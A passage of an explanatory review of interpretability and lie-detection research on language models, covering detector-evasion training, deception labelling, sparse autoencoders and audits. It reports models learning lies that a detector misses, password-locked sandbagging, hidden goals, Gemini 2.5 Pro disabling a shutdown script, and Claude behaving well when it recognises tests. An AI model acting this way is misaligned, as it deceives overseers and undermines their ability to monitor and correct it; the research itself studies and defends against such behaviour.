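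Under GRPO, a model writes several answers to each question and learns which get the highest reward, so it can search for lies that the detector misses. DPO trains a model on fixed pairs of answers, without having it try new ones. Models trained with DPO lied less than 25% of the time with any realistic detector.

The other important setting was a penalty for moving too far from the original model. GRPO maximised

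J = R − βD

where R is the reward, D measures how different the trained model's answers are from those of the original, and β sets the size of the penalty. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a large β brought lying close to zero. With β below 0.05, about 90% of the answers were lies that the detector missed, and they became increasingly repetitive and odd.

Cundy and Gleave concluded that training with a lie detector could work if the detector caught more than 90% of lies, the training method allowed little exploration and the penalty was strong. They also recommended keeping a separate monitor out of training to check for evasion. These conditions may be hard to meet in practice, because developers of reasoning models have been using smaller and smaller penalties, and a more capable model might learn to evade a detector from fewer successful lies. The experiment used one dataset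 and models with at most eight billion parameters, so the exact thresholds probably won't carry over to larger systems.

### Examples that are hard to label

To evaluate a detector, researchers need responses they know to be deceptive and others they know to be honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all at Google DeepMind, argued in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody has the necessary examples of strategic deception. They questioned the tests behind the strategic deception probe, which Chughtai had helped build as a co-author of the paper by Goldowsky-Dill.

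Apparent deception may be only a reflex. A dog that whines at the door as though it needs the toilet, then goes outside and plays, may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. One test is whether it changes tactics when the owner is plainly sceptical. Researchers would have to run similar tests on a model that writes misleading answers, because a detector that recognises reflexes might not recognise deliberate deception.

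A model that says something false may also be playing a part. In one test from MASK, a widely used set of honesty tests, the model is a secret agent guarding documents, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded as if writing fiction, describing its rigid posture and steady voice between lines of dialogue. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would probably write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher or an engineer. Saying something false as part of a role isn't an attempt to deceive the user, so a false answer in this test is weak evidence of lying. The same is true of the insider trading scenario.

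Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. Gemini kept to this identity under questioning and was very difficult to talk out of it. The effect disappeared when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. If the first prompt changed Gemini's beliefs about itself, its false answers were honest, and a researcher who labelled them as lies would be training or testing a lie detector on incorrect labels.

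Smith and colleagues considered several ways around these problems. A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, sometimes states an intention to deceive, which makes the deception easy to label. But a detector tested only on such cases might miss deception that a model doesn't write down. The team had also hoped to train a known belief into a model and then have it lie about that belief, but they realised they would face the same problem when checking whether the model had really acquired the belief.

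Smith and colleagues accepted that a detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones, but pointed out that nobody can currently test this. They added that a company would want evidence before pausing a product because of a detector's alarm. They did not recommend giving up, and suggested studying AI agents, because an agent's actions can contradict what it has said, and learning more about how a model's beliefs persist from one context to another.

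### Asking the model instead

In the same month, November 2025, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, compared probes with simpler methods. The team, which included Roger, used versions of Anthropic's Claude models in five settings:

| Setting | What the model lies about |
|---|---|
| Harm pressure | Answers to multiple-choice questions, if the user seems to want to cause harm |
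| Password lock | Solutions to mathematics problems, unless the prompt contains a password |
| Secret constraint | An encrypted instruction, which it follows but denies knowing about |
| Hidden goal | Its trained habit of exploiting biases in the system that scores its answers |
| MASK | Facts that its assigned role gives it a reason to deny |

Wang and colleagues let the methods train on unrelated labelled examples, such as ordinary true and false facts, but not on labelled examples from these settings. This rule reproduces the situation in which people would most need a lie detector, when they can't check the answers themselves.

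The simplest method showed the model a transcript of its own response and asked whether it contained anything false. Its average AUROC was 0.82. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest response, so guessing scores 0.5. The best method asked the same question of a version of the model with extra honesty training, and scored 0.88. Truth probes did worse than these simple techniques. The extra training also made the models more honest, raising the average share of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and prompts that encouraged honesty took it to 65%.

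A baseline this strong makes probes look less valuable, but its strength may not last. Researchers had trained some of these models to lie, but not to defend their lies when later asked to judge a transcript. A more capable deceptive system might do both. Monitoring activations was attractive because it doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. Later Anthropic research also found that lie detectors fine-tuned for the task sometimes barely beat prompted models, and that larger prompted models often beat the detectors.

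In *Did you lie?*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to answer the objection about labels. Irving had earlier proposed debate. The team examined seven families of models that others had trained to misbehave or keep secrets, and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. It then trained 13 new ones. Some of these work out the user's gender in their chain of thought and use it in their advice, but deny knowing it when the user asks. The team also checked that the hidden knowledge affected the models' behaviour on new tasks.

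When a prompt told or encouraged models to lie, the detectors had a typical accuracy of 81% to 85%, counting lies and honest answers equally, and they generally did better on more capable models. On the 13 models trained to lie, most of them did far worse:

| Detector | Accuracy on trained lying |
|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe | 52% |
| Unrelated follow-up questions | 50% |
| New probe, which reads activations after the question "did you lie?" | 65% |
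| Reading the chain of thought | 82% |

Guessing would score 50%. The last detector had an advantage because the team had used the chain of thought to confirm that the models were lying. The new probe did well when a prompt told a model to conceal the user's gender, but failed when the model had been trained to conceal it. This suggests that the probe fails because of the training, not the subject of the lie.

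The test that avoids one of the main labelling problems therefore gives a much worse result than the 2025 scores. It can also include only lies that are detectable in some way, because researchers must find some sign of what a model really believes before they can prove that it is lying. Cooney and colleagues concluded that current methods cannot support confident claims about when a model is lying, though the methods might still help as one tool among several. They recommended redesigning detectors to read more than one layer and training them on many kinds of dishonest model.

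### The partial return of label-free methods

Supervised probes did not show how to get the truth from a model when nobody can supply the labels, which was the problem CCS was meant to solve. In 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues returned to this problem in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, has a model label a set of examples and searches for labels that fit together. A variant that needs less compute puts a few labelled examples in a prompt, asks the model to label more, and uses its answers as the examples for the next round.

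Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, again including Roger, later tested the less compute-intensive variant, CCS and several other methods on three difficulties they expected in real use. One difficulty, also described in the DeepMind paper, was that something other than truth may be more prominent in the activations. When tested on political claims, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead of accuracy, even though the prompt was clearly about accuracy.

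Another difficulty is that real examples are often lopsided, because an AI system that usually behaves well provides few examples of bad behaviour. If the right answer is almost always "No", the averages that CCS subtracts during normalisation contain much of the difference between true and false, so subtracting them removes it. Even so, several methods did surprisingly well on school mathematics with almost no correct solutions in the training data. But on a more realistic task, telling safe computer commands from malicious ones, they did poorly even when the two were equally common, and often worse when nearly all the commands were safe.

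The third difficulty was questions without a factual answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with statements of political values, on which a good method should express uncertainty. Many methods were at least as confident about the political statements as about the mathematics. The variant that reuses its own labels marked every politically liberal answer as correct.

They also tried two remedies. The first combines the CCS loss on hard questions with a supervised loss on easy ones:

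L = L(CCS, hard questions) + λ L(supervised, easy questions)

where λ sets how much the easy questions count. In the film review example, a probe that tracked Alice would still have a perfect CCS loss, but it would do badly on easy questions that she got wrong. The labels don't have to cover the hard questions. They only have to rule out the wrong candidates. This is a practical way to attempt the selection among truth-like features that Burns had proposed in 2022.

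The second remedy combines the outputs of many probes, in the hope that at least one of them tracks the truth. Each probe's weight depends on either how often it agrees with the others or how well it does on easy labelled questions. One such combination was not misled by political leaning, but it failed a similar test with online comments.

Both remedies sometimes helped, but no method was reliable on all three difficulties. Canavan and colleagues warned that a label-free method could fail unnoticed, because people would use it where they had no answers to check it against. Success on standard mathematics problems would give those users false confidence, so the researchers recommended testing these methods in future work on data with the same difficulties as the intended use.

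## Sparse autoencoders and the negative results, 2023 to March 2025

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds thousands of directions in a model's activations without labels, and researchers work out afterwards what each one means. With a probe, they have to decide in advance what a single direction should represent, so SAEs appealed to people who wanted to find things in a model that they had not thought to look for. Interpretability researchers put a great deal of work into SAEs from late 2023. In March 2025, after a run of poor results, a Google DeepMind team that was among those most invested in SAEs gave basic research on them a lower priority.

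### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single number in a model's activations may be high for unrelated texts, which makes the model harder to understand than if each number stood for one concept. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a layer represents more concepts than it has numbers by using a different direction for each concept and allowing the directions to overlap. Two numbers allow only two directions at right angles, but (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) could represent three concepts, provided that the model rarely uses several of them at once.

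An SAE tries to recover these directions. It is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list f, with one entry for each unit, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

f = T(Ax + b)

x̂ = Df + c

A and D are tables of weights, b and c are lists of constants, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each column of D is one unit's direction. T sets a unit to zero unless its value is above a threshold. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small on average:

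L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active units)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, in which λ sets the price of each active unit.

Suppose the activations are (3, 4.2) and the SAE has the three directions above. If the encoder uses the same directions and no constants, the units get the values 3, 4.2 and

0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4.2 = 5.16

With a threshold of 4.5, only the third unit is active. The decoder multiplies that unit's direction by 5.16 and gets roughly (3.10, 4.13), a squared error of about 0.014. If λ is 0.5, the loss is about 0.51. The first two units together would reproduce the activations exactly, but with a loss of 1. Because training minimizes the loss, the SAE learns to use the single unit and discards a little of the information in the activations. The discarded information became important in the later tests.

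Researchers name a unit by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, or by having a language model read them and write a description. If every unit had a clear meaning and the reconstruction were nearly perfect, researchers would have a readable list of the concepts the model under study was using at any moment. They could also raise or lower a unit's activation and see how that model's behaviour changed.

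Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the units against, so researchers mostly compared SAEs by how well they reconstructed activations for a given number of active units, and by how well the automatic descriptions predicted when a unit would be active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs get similar scores on the second measure whether the model is trained or has random weights. A model with random weights has learned no concepts, so a good score is poor evidence that an SAE has found any.

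### Four hundred autoencoders

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*. That paper and one by Cunningham and colleagues started most of the later work. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method to one of the company's own models, which was much more modern. Researchers also kept redesigning the SAE. A table in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* lists eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, and members of the DeepMind team worked on four of them.

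By April 2024, the Google DeepMind team's two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. The update announcing these goals also described attempts to work around the lack of a list of true concepts. The team trained SAEs on toy models whose workings it already knew, but one kind was hard to build and the other was too simple for the team to learn much from it about language models.

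SAEs are expensive to train, which kept many academic groups from working on them. To try to remove this obstacle, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released *Gemma Scope* in August 2024, a set of more than 400 SAEs for Gemma 2, Google's family of freely downloadable language models. The SAEs covered every layer of the two smaller models and some layers of the largest, and had over 30 million units in total. Training them took more than a fifth of the compute that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, and the team stored about 20 pebibytes (over 20 million gigabytes) of activations.

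Lieberum and colleagues hoped that SAEs would eventually help people correct hallucinations, explain unexpected behaviour and prevent deception by AI agents. But they called the technique immature and listed finding productive uses for it as an open problem. They also said researchers had not agreed on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality. Vikrant Varma, one of Lieberum's co-authors, had co-led the DeepMind paper criticising contrast-consistent search the year before.

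Gemma Scope let outsiders test SAEs on practical tasks, and most of the negative results of the next seven months came from people who used it.

### Unlearning and steering

The first of these results concerned unlearning. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons from two small Gemma models. Arthur Conmy was a member of the DeepMind team. The researchers used 1,273 multiple-choice questions, and for the older model they kept only the 172 it answered correctly in every ordering of the four options, to exclude lucky guesses.

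The first experiment changed one unit, which was active on text about natural selection and adaptation. The test question was about antibiotic resistance in bats, and the unmodified model answered it correctly with over 99% confidence. Setting the unit to zero whenever it was active made no noticeable difference. Setting it to about −20 made the model choose a wrong answer with over 99% confidence, and hardly affected its predictions on ordinary web text. The change worked for 19 of the 24 possible orderings of the answer options.

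Removing more knowledge required changing 10 to 20 units at once, and the side effects grew. At similar levels of unlearning, the SAE method did more damage than an existing fine-tuning method to the model's answers on unrelated subjects, such as history and geography. It did less damage to the model's predictions on web text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that SAE-based unlearning could succeed only if SAEs or the way they are used changed a great deal.

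In January 2025, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs on 500 concepts with two sizes of Gemma 2. One task was to detect whether a text contained a concept. The other was steering, in which researchers change a model's activations as it writes so that the concept appears in its answer. A language model gave each answer up to two points each for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low.

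| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for it in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE unit chosen by its automatic description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE unit chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. "Difference in means" takes the model's average activations on texts with the concept, subtracts its average activations on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. This method needs some labelled examples and almost no compute, and it beat the SAE at both tasks.

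The 500 concepts were descriptions of Gemma Scope's own units, so an SAE should have had a unit for each. Detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues ignored the descriptions and picked the unit that best separated labelled examples. They acknowledged that many of the descriptions were wrong or too shallow. Better detection did not improve steering, though. None of the methods that work on activations steered as well as prompting the model, and linear probes, which were very good at detection, steered even worse than SAEs.

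Some later work was more favourable to SAEs. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) claims success at unlearning, where Farrell and colleagues had reported discouraging results. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that SAEs could come close to the LoRA score on the steering benchmark if a supervised procedure chose and described the units. This suggests the 2025 comparison had underrated SAEs. They still fell short of prompting, however, and the supervised procedure gives up part of their original appeal, which was that they needed no labels.

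### Probing on 113 datasets

SAEs seemed more likely to help with probing. An ordinary probe trained on few or unreliable examples can easily learn a coincidental pattern in the training data. A probe limited to a handful of meaningful units should be able to fit fewer such patterns.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, published in February 2025, tested this idea on 113 datasets. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Kantamneni and colleagues chose the 16 or 128 units whose average values differed most between a task's two classes, and trained a probe on those alone.

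They then compared two imagined researchers. The first tries five ordinary methods on a validation set and keeps the best one for each dataset, and the second can also choose SAE probes. With plenty of balanced data, the second researcher chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and did slightly worse on new examples on average. An extra option can make results worse because the method that does best on the validation set may not do best on new examples.

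SAEs did not help in the harder conditions either. Kantamneni and colleagues reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and mislabeled up to half of the training examples. They also changed the test data in eight of the datasets, for instance by translating the text, and SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones on the changed data.

For example, in one translated task the probe had to recognise sentences containing the phrase "living room". A single unit did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 on French sentences. The unit was active for the English words but not for their French translation, so it had not captured the general concept its description suggested.

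Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to explain why Anthropic researchers had reported a small advantage for SAE probes in 2024. The Anthropic probes used each unit's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value at the last word. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, SAE probes beat ordinary probes 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes were also given a good way to combine information from the whole text.

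SAEs had one clear success, on a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE unit that responded to ungrammatical text repeatedly conflicted with the labels, and the labels were often wrong. An ordinary probe trained on the faulty labels could also find many of the mislabelled sentences, but the SAE unit classified those sentences considerably more accurately.

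In a comparison of eight SAE designs, newer designs reconstructed activations better but gave no statistically significant improvement in probing. Researchers had spent more than a year improving reconstruction, which did not seem to make SAEs more useful for this task.

### Google DeepMind's own test

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had meanwhile run their own test. Seven of the eight researchers had worked on Gemma Scope. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already enable something that was hard to do without them. They wanted an objectively measurable task that other people cared about and that might favour SAEs, so they chose detecting harmful requests to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

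A probe had to recognise a harmful request even when a jailbreak disguised it. It also had to recognise when an alarming text was part of a harmless request, such as one to count the words in it. The out-of-distribution test used different sources, different jailbreaks and different harmless requests:

| | Training | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 4,046 | 3,850 |
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful) and Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and an internal chat dataset |
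| Jailbreaks | Three role-play prompts and a computer-generated string of text | Two other published jailbreak prompts |
| Harmless requests | Count the words; ignore one instruction in a list | Repeat in capitals; find synonyms |

The team compared "dense" probes, which are ordinary linear probes on all the activations, with probes on a few SAE units. It expected the dense probes to perform better on familiar prompts and the SAE probes on unfamiliar ones.

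The dense probes were almost perfect on both, with an AUROC above 0.999 on the out-of-distribution test. Probes on a single unit could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 units could, but they did worse than the dense probes on the out-of-distribution test. The post's summary calls the difference distinct, but the detailed results show a smaller one. Probes on five or more units closed most of the gap, and the best single unit sometimes came close.

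The team had trained the original SAEs on ordinary text, not on conversations, so the SAEs might have missed concepts that matter in chat. Smith and colleagues fine-tuned them on chat data to make the comparison fairer, but this closed only about half of the gap to the dense probes. Several fine-tuning methods gave similar results.

They also trained probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, without limiting the number of units. On the training and validation prompts, these probes scored within about 0.002 of probes trained on the original activations. On the out-of-distribution test, they scored 0.048 lower with the original SAEs and 0.039 lower with the fine-tuned ones. The SAEs had evidently discarded information that the probes needed for unfamiliar prompts.

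SAEs did help the team clean its data. Early on, one of the SAE units that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was a question-mark detector, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such clues before the main comparison. This also helped the dense probes, which could otherwise have learned the same clues, so the test was slightly unfair to SAEs. The team thought it could probably have found the clues by other means, given more time.

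Smith and colleagues could not say why the SAE probes had underperformed. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not have helped. The SAEs might also have missed some of the right concepts or learned them badly, or they might have represented misleading clues as clearly as the real signal. Training better SAEs would solve only some of these problems.

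### The decision of March 2025

The team would not have changed direction because of its own result alone, but Kantamneni, Farrell, Wu and their colleagues had each tested SAEs on a different task and found that they did no better than simpler methods, or did worse. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had just found that linear probes also beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. SAEs had known defects, such as units that stay inactive on texts where their concept is present. The few successes against a proper baseline mostly involved narrow tasks with simple concepts, such as stopping a model from writing a certain code pattern.

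Smith and colleagues' main argument was that good uses for SAEs had been hard to find. A single failure is weak evidence, because SAEs might suit some other task. But if SAEs were a big step forward for interpretability, they argued, it should not be so difficult to find a convincing task where they beat a baseline. The research community had invested heavily in SAEs, which made most sense when they seemed likely to transform the whole field. The team no longer expected that, and suspected that the field had invested too much.

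The evidence was less varied than the list of names suggests. Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote the probing study, Conmy co-wrote the unlearning study, and Nanda had advised Wu and colleagues on how to choose units. All four projects relied at least partly on Gemma Scope, so a weakness in those SAEs could have affected all of them. However, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main experiments with another group's SAEs on a Llama model. The researchers also seem unlikely to have wanted SAEs to fail, since several of them had spent the previous year building them.

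Smith and colleagues did not commit to giving up on SAEs, which they still expected to be useful for some purposes, especially investigating puzzling model behaviour. They would consider returning to basic research if they found an important and tractable question, or if others made significant progress on the main defects. They advised people who stayed in the area to stop pursuing small gains in reconstruction and to study what limited SAEs on practical tasks.

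For its own work, the team named three other directions:

- model diffing, which compares two versions of a model to find out what changed between them
- interpreting "model organisms" of deception, which are models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive so that they can study them
- interpreting "thinking" models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer

All three are still interpretability research, so the team stayed in the same field while changing its methods and questions. It published a fuller account of its new approach in December 2025.

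The decision came eleven months after the team made SAEs its main goal, seven months after the release of Gemma Scope, and five months after the paper by Farrell and colleagues.

### What the test shows

Researchers disagreed about the test as soon as the post came out. Tom McGrath, another interpretability researcher, said that unsupervised learning was the only way to learn something new about a model, and that this was what excited him. Nanda answered that people had at first hoped SAEs would not only find unexpected concepts but also represent them crisply and, ideally, break a model's activations down completely. He still thought SAEs were promising for finding unexpected concepts, but said the team had tested the other two hopes.

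Samuel Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, did not think a poor result for probes on a few SAE units was evidence that the SAE was flawed. Even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into concepts people can understand, with nothing missing, he thought such a probe might still generalise no better than a dense probe. He thought the experiment had tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts, and he had never found the arguments that they would especially strong. In his view, the result showed a limit of interpretability in general, on a task where there had been little reason to expect it to help.

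Nanda replied that the probing experiment was only one of his reasons for changing his mind, though it was more emotionally striking than the others. He also defended the test, arguing that if people are to justify SAEs by their practical value, SAEs should help with tasks that matter, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been content if the SAEs had done slightly worse than the dense probes. The size of the gap suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a real concept in the model or because the SAEs were poor.

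Marks's argument about the perfect SAE is good, and the team partly conceded it, writing in the post that they had become unsure whether even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. The experiment with reconstructed activations is harder for him to dismiss. A perfect SAE would reproduce the activations exactly, so probes on its reconstruction would lose nothing. The drop of 0.048 therefore reflects a flaw in these SAEs, and Marks accepted that poor reconstruction should lower people's opinion of SAEs in particular.

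Another commenter objected that the test started with a human concept of harm and then looked for it inside the model. The model might use a slightly different concept, and an SAE that had found the model's version would lose to a probe trained on the human one, even though the SAE would be more useful for understanding the model. The commenter suggested testing whether SAE units could predict what the model would do next, such as refuse a request. That would be a fairer test of SAEs as a way to understand models, but detecting harmful requests requires the human concept.

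Marks proposed a different test, in which people read descriptions of the units and decide which ones a classifier may use. He and his colleagues had done this with a classifier that guessed people's occupations from short biographies and relied partly on their gender. They removed the units related to gender without needing examples labelled by gender. Other researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks admitted the task was easier than he had thought, but still believed few other methods could solve harder problems of this kind.

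Marks had always treated SAEs as a sophisticated way of grouping a model's activations, and he agreed that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts had good reason to be disappointed. The two sides differed over how far that disappointment should extend beyond SAEs. Marks argued that when a method that involves no interpretability beats an SAE, people should almost always lower their expectations of interpretability as a whole. He counted a linear probe used only as a classifier among such methods. Conmy, who co-wrote the post, had already lowered his expectations. He said that since the first experiments he had done little mechanistic interpretability and had instead worked on evaluations and other uses of models' internals.

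## How laboratories responded on sparse autoencoders after March 2025

In March 2025, after several groups had found sparse autoencoders (SAEs) no better than simpler methods, Google DeepMind's interpretability team deprioritized basic research on them. Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools, kept using SAEs. Anthropic extended them into tools for tracing a model's computation. OpenAI also trained networks that people might be able to understand without an SAE, and Goodfire began to decompose a network's weights instead of its activations.

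### Google DeepMind's change of method

Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained its new approach in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had given up on complete reverse-engineering, or working out everything a network does from its internal parts. Its members now pick a goal that should help advanced AI turn out well, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when someone is testing them. They then look for a proxy task, which in this example is reducing that behaviour in a current model. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they should check whether their findings help with some task.

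The researchers also try the simplest methods first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought and suspected that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied, and they ended the investigation without examining its activations.

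The post criticizes the team's own work on SAEs in 2024. The team had hoped that SAEs would give a readable version of any activation, and it measured progress by their reconstruction scores. Perfect reconstruction would have been very useful but was very unlikely. The scores improved, but the researchers did not know how much error was acceptable or what an SAE with slightly less error could do. Google DeepMind now calls this a significant tactical error that made progress much slower than it could have been. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

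The team learned more once it tested SAEs on practical tasks. SAEs were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. For example, researchers had used them to discover that a model represents whether it knows facts about a particular person or thing. But when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, SAEs performed worse than linear probes and steering vectors.

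### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The post's main example comes from Anthropic, which audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in September 2025. In Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers tried to suppress this awareness with a steering vector. They recorded the model's activations on a prompt saying that it was in a test and on one saying that it was talking to a real user, and took the difference:

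v = h(test) − h(real)

They then subtracted this vector from the activations h while the model worked on the alignment tests:

h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength of the change. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. According to Google DeepMind, a vector from a single pair of prompts was the best method, and SAEs did not beat it. The team admitted that in 2024 it would have predicted that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier.

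The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did use SAEs, however. Hua notes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that SAE units related to evaluations became active more often over the later stages of training. This gave the auditors a sign, besides the model's own remarks, that it was growing more aware of being tested. They also used some of these units to steer the model. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model was still at least as aligned as earlier Claude models when this awareness was suppressed.

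The 8% figure also calls for caution, because the vector might contain something related to misbehaviour as well as to testing, and subtracting it could then cause misbehaviour that would never otherwise occur. Google DeepMind doubted that this had happened but thought researchers should check for it. The case is good evidence for trying a simple method before a complicated one, but weaker evidence against using SAEs to notice problems, since someone has to suspect evaluation awareness before writing a pair of prompts about it.

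### A larger set of autoencoders

The same team released its largest set of SAEs to date less than three weeks after its December post. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers the whole Gemma 3 family, up to the 27-billion-parameter model. To produce it, the team stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first Gemma Scope, and trained more than a trillion parameters in total. Each SAE trained on a base model has a second version fine-tuned for the chat model. The lack of good SAEs for chat had been one of the difficulties in the team's 2025 experiment with harmful requests.

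In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Google DeepMind team repeated that it had deprioritised fundamental research on tools such as sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and said it hoped they would be useful to others. In the technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) wrote that they were responding to a surge of work that used SAEs to study how models produce complex behaviour, and that the quality of the research done with their first release had encouraged them.

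The lower priority therefore applied to the question the team had worked on in 2024, whether better SAEs could lead to a full account of what a model represents. It did not mean less computing power for SAEs, at least in this project. Some work on SAE methods also continued, because McDougall and colleagues had to invent a new way to start the training of SAEs that span several layers. The release can't all have come from older plans, because it includes a cross-layer transcoder, a type of network that the paper connects with work Anthropic published in March 2025.

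### Circuit tracing at Anthropic

In the same month as DeepMind's decision, Anthropic published two papers on circuit tracing, a method for following the steps a model takes to reach a response. In the second, the company applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its production models, according to the index of its *Transformer Circuits Thread*.

An SAE describes a model's activations at one point, but it does not show how one set of activations leads to the next. A transcoder tries to imitate a block of calculation inside the model. It has the same two parts as an SAE, but it takes the block's input and predicts the block's output y, so the first term of its loss measures the error in the prediction ŷ:

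L = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ × (number of active units)

In a cross-layer transcoder, a unit that reads the activations at one layer can also contribute to the predicted outputs of later layers.

This makes it possible to calculate how much one unit directly affects another. If researchers hold fixed the model's attention pattern, which controls how information moves between words, and the way it rescales its activations, the effect of unit i on a later unit j is

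fᵢ × (dᵢ · aⱼ)

where fᵢ is the value of the first unit, dᵢ is the direction it writes and aⱼ is the direction the second unit reads. If fᵢ is 3 and the two directions have a product of 0.5, the first unit adds 1.5 to the second. An attribution graph shows the strongest of these effects, from the prompt to the answer.

Anthropic used such a graph while auditing Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers gave the model a sum with the answer 491 and a calculating tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. In the graph, units for "ends in 91" were active while the model was still reading the sum, and they influenced its report more than the units for the tool's result did. The model had worked out the answer beforehand and reported that instead of the tool's result. A probe could have confirmed this only if someone had thought to train one for numbers ending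 in 91.

Cross-layer transcoders also have problems, including one described in a February 2026 post, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*. The transcoder's loss suggests how this problem could arise. Suppose a model works out B from A, and then C from B. A transcoder could use one unit for each step, which adds 2λ to the loss. It could also use a single unit that responds to A and writes both B and C, which adds only λ. The single unit may predict the outputs just as well, but the graph would then show A leading directly to C.

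Another problem is that researchers may misjudge what a unit does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) described two units that were both active on text about the colour green and both favoured the word "green". When researchers suppressed one of them, the model changed its answer about the colour of grass to red. Suppressing the other, which turned out to be about the colour codes that programmers use, left the answer unchanged. The researchers collected ten groups of similar-looking units, each containing only one that affected the model's answer, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the units in each group. They scored the position of the right unit from 0 for first to 1 for last, so guessing would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.446 with the usual information about each unit, which improved to 0.355 when it could also see which later units each one was connected to. Ten groups is a small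 sample, but the first score is close to guessing, which is a poor result for the descriptions people normally rely on.

### A negative result from Anthropic's own audits

Anthropic's interpretability researchers help examine the company's models before release, which gave them a more immediate use for SAEs than tracing circuits. In the assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, they used SAE units with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", according to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*.

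To find out whether such tools work, Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked teams who didn't know the goal to discover it. Google DeepMind praised this exercise as a proxy task that is about understanding a model. But it pointed out that the teams had the training data, which contained some obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate search for those documents.

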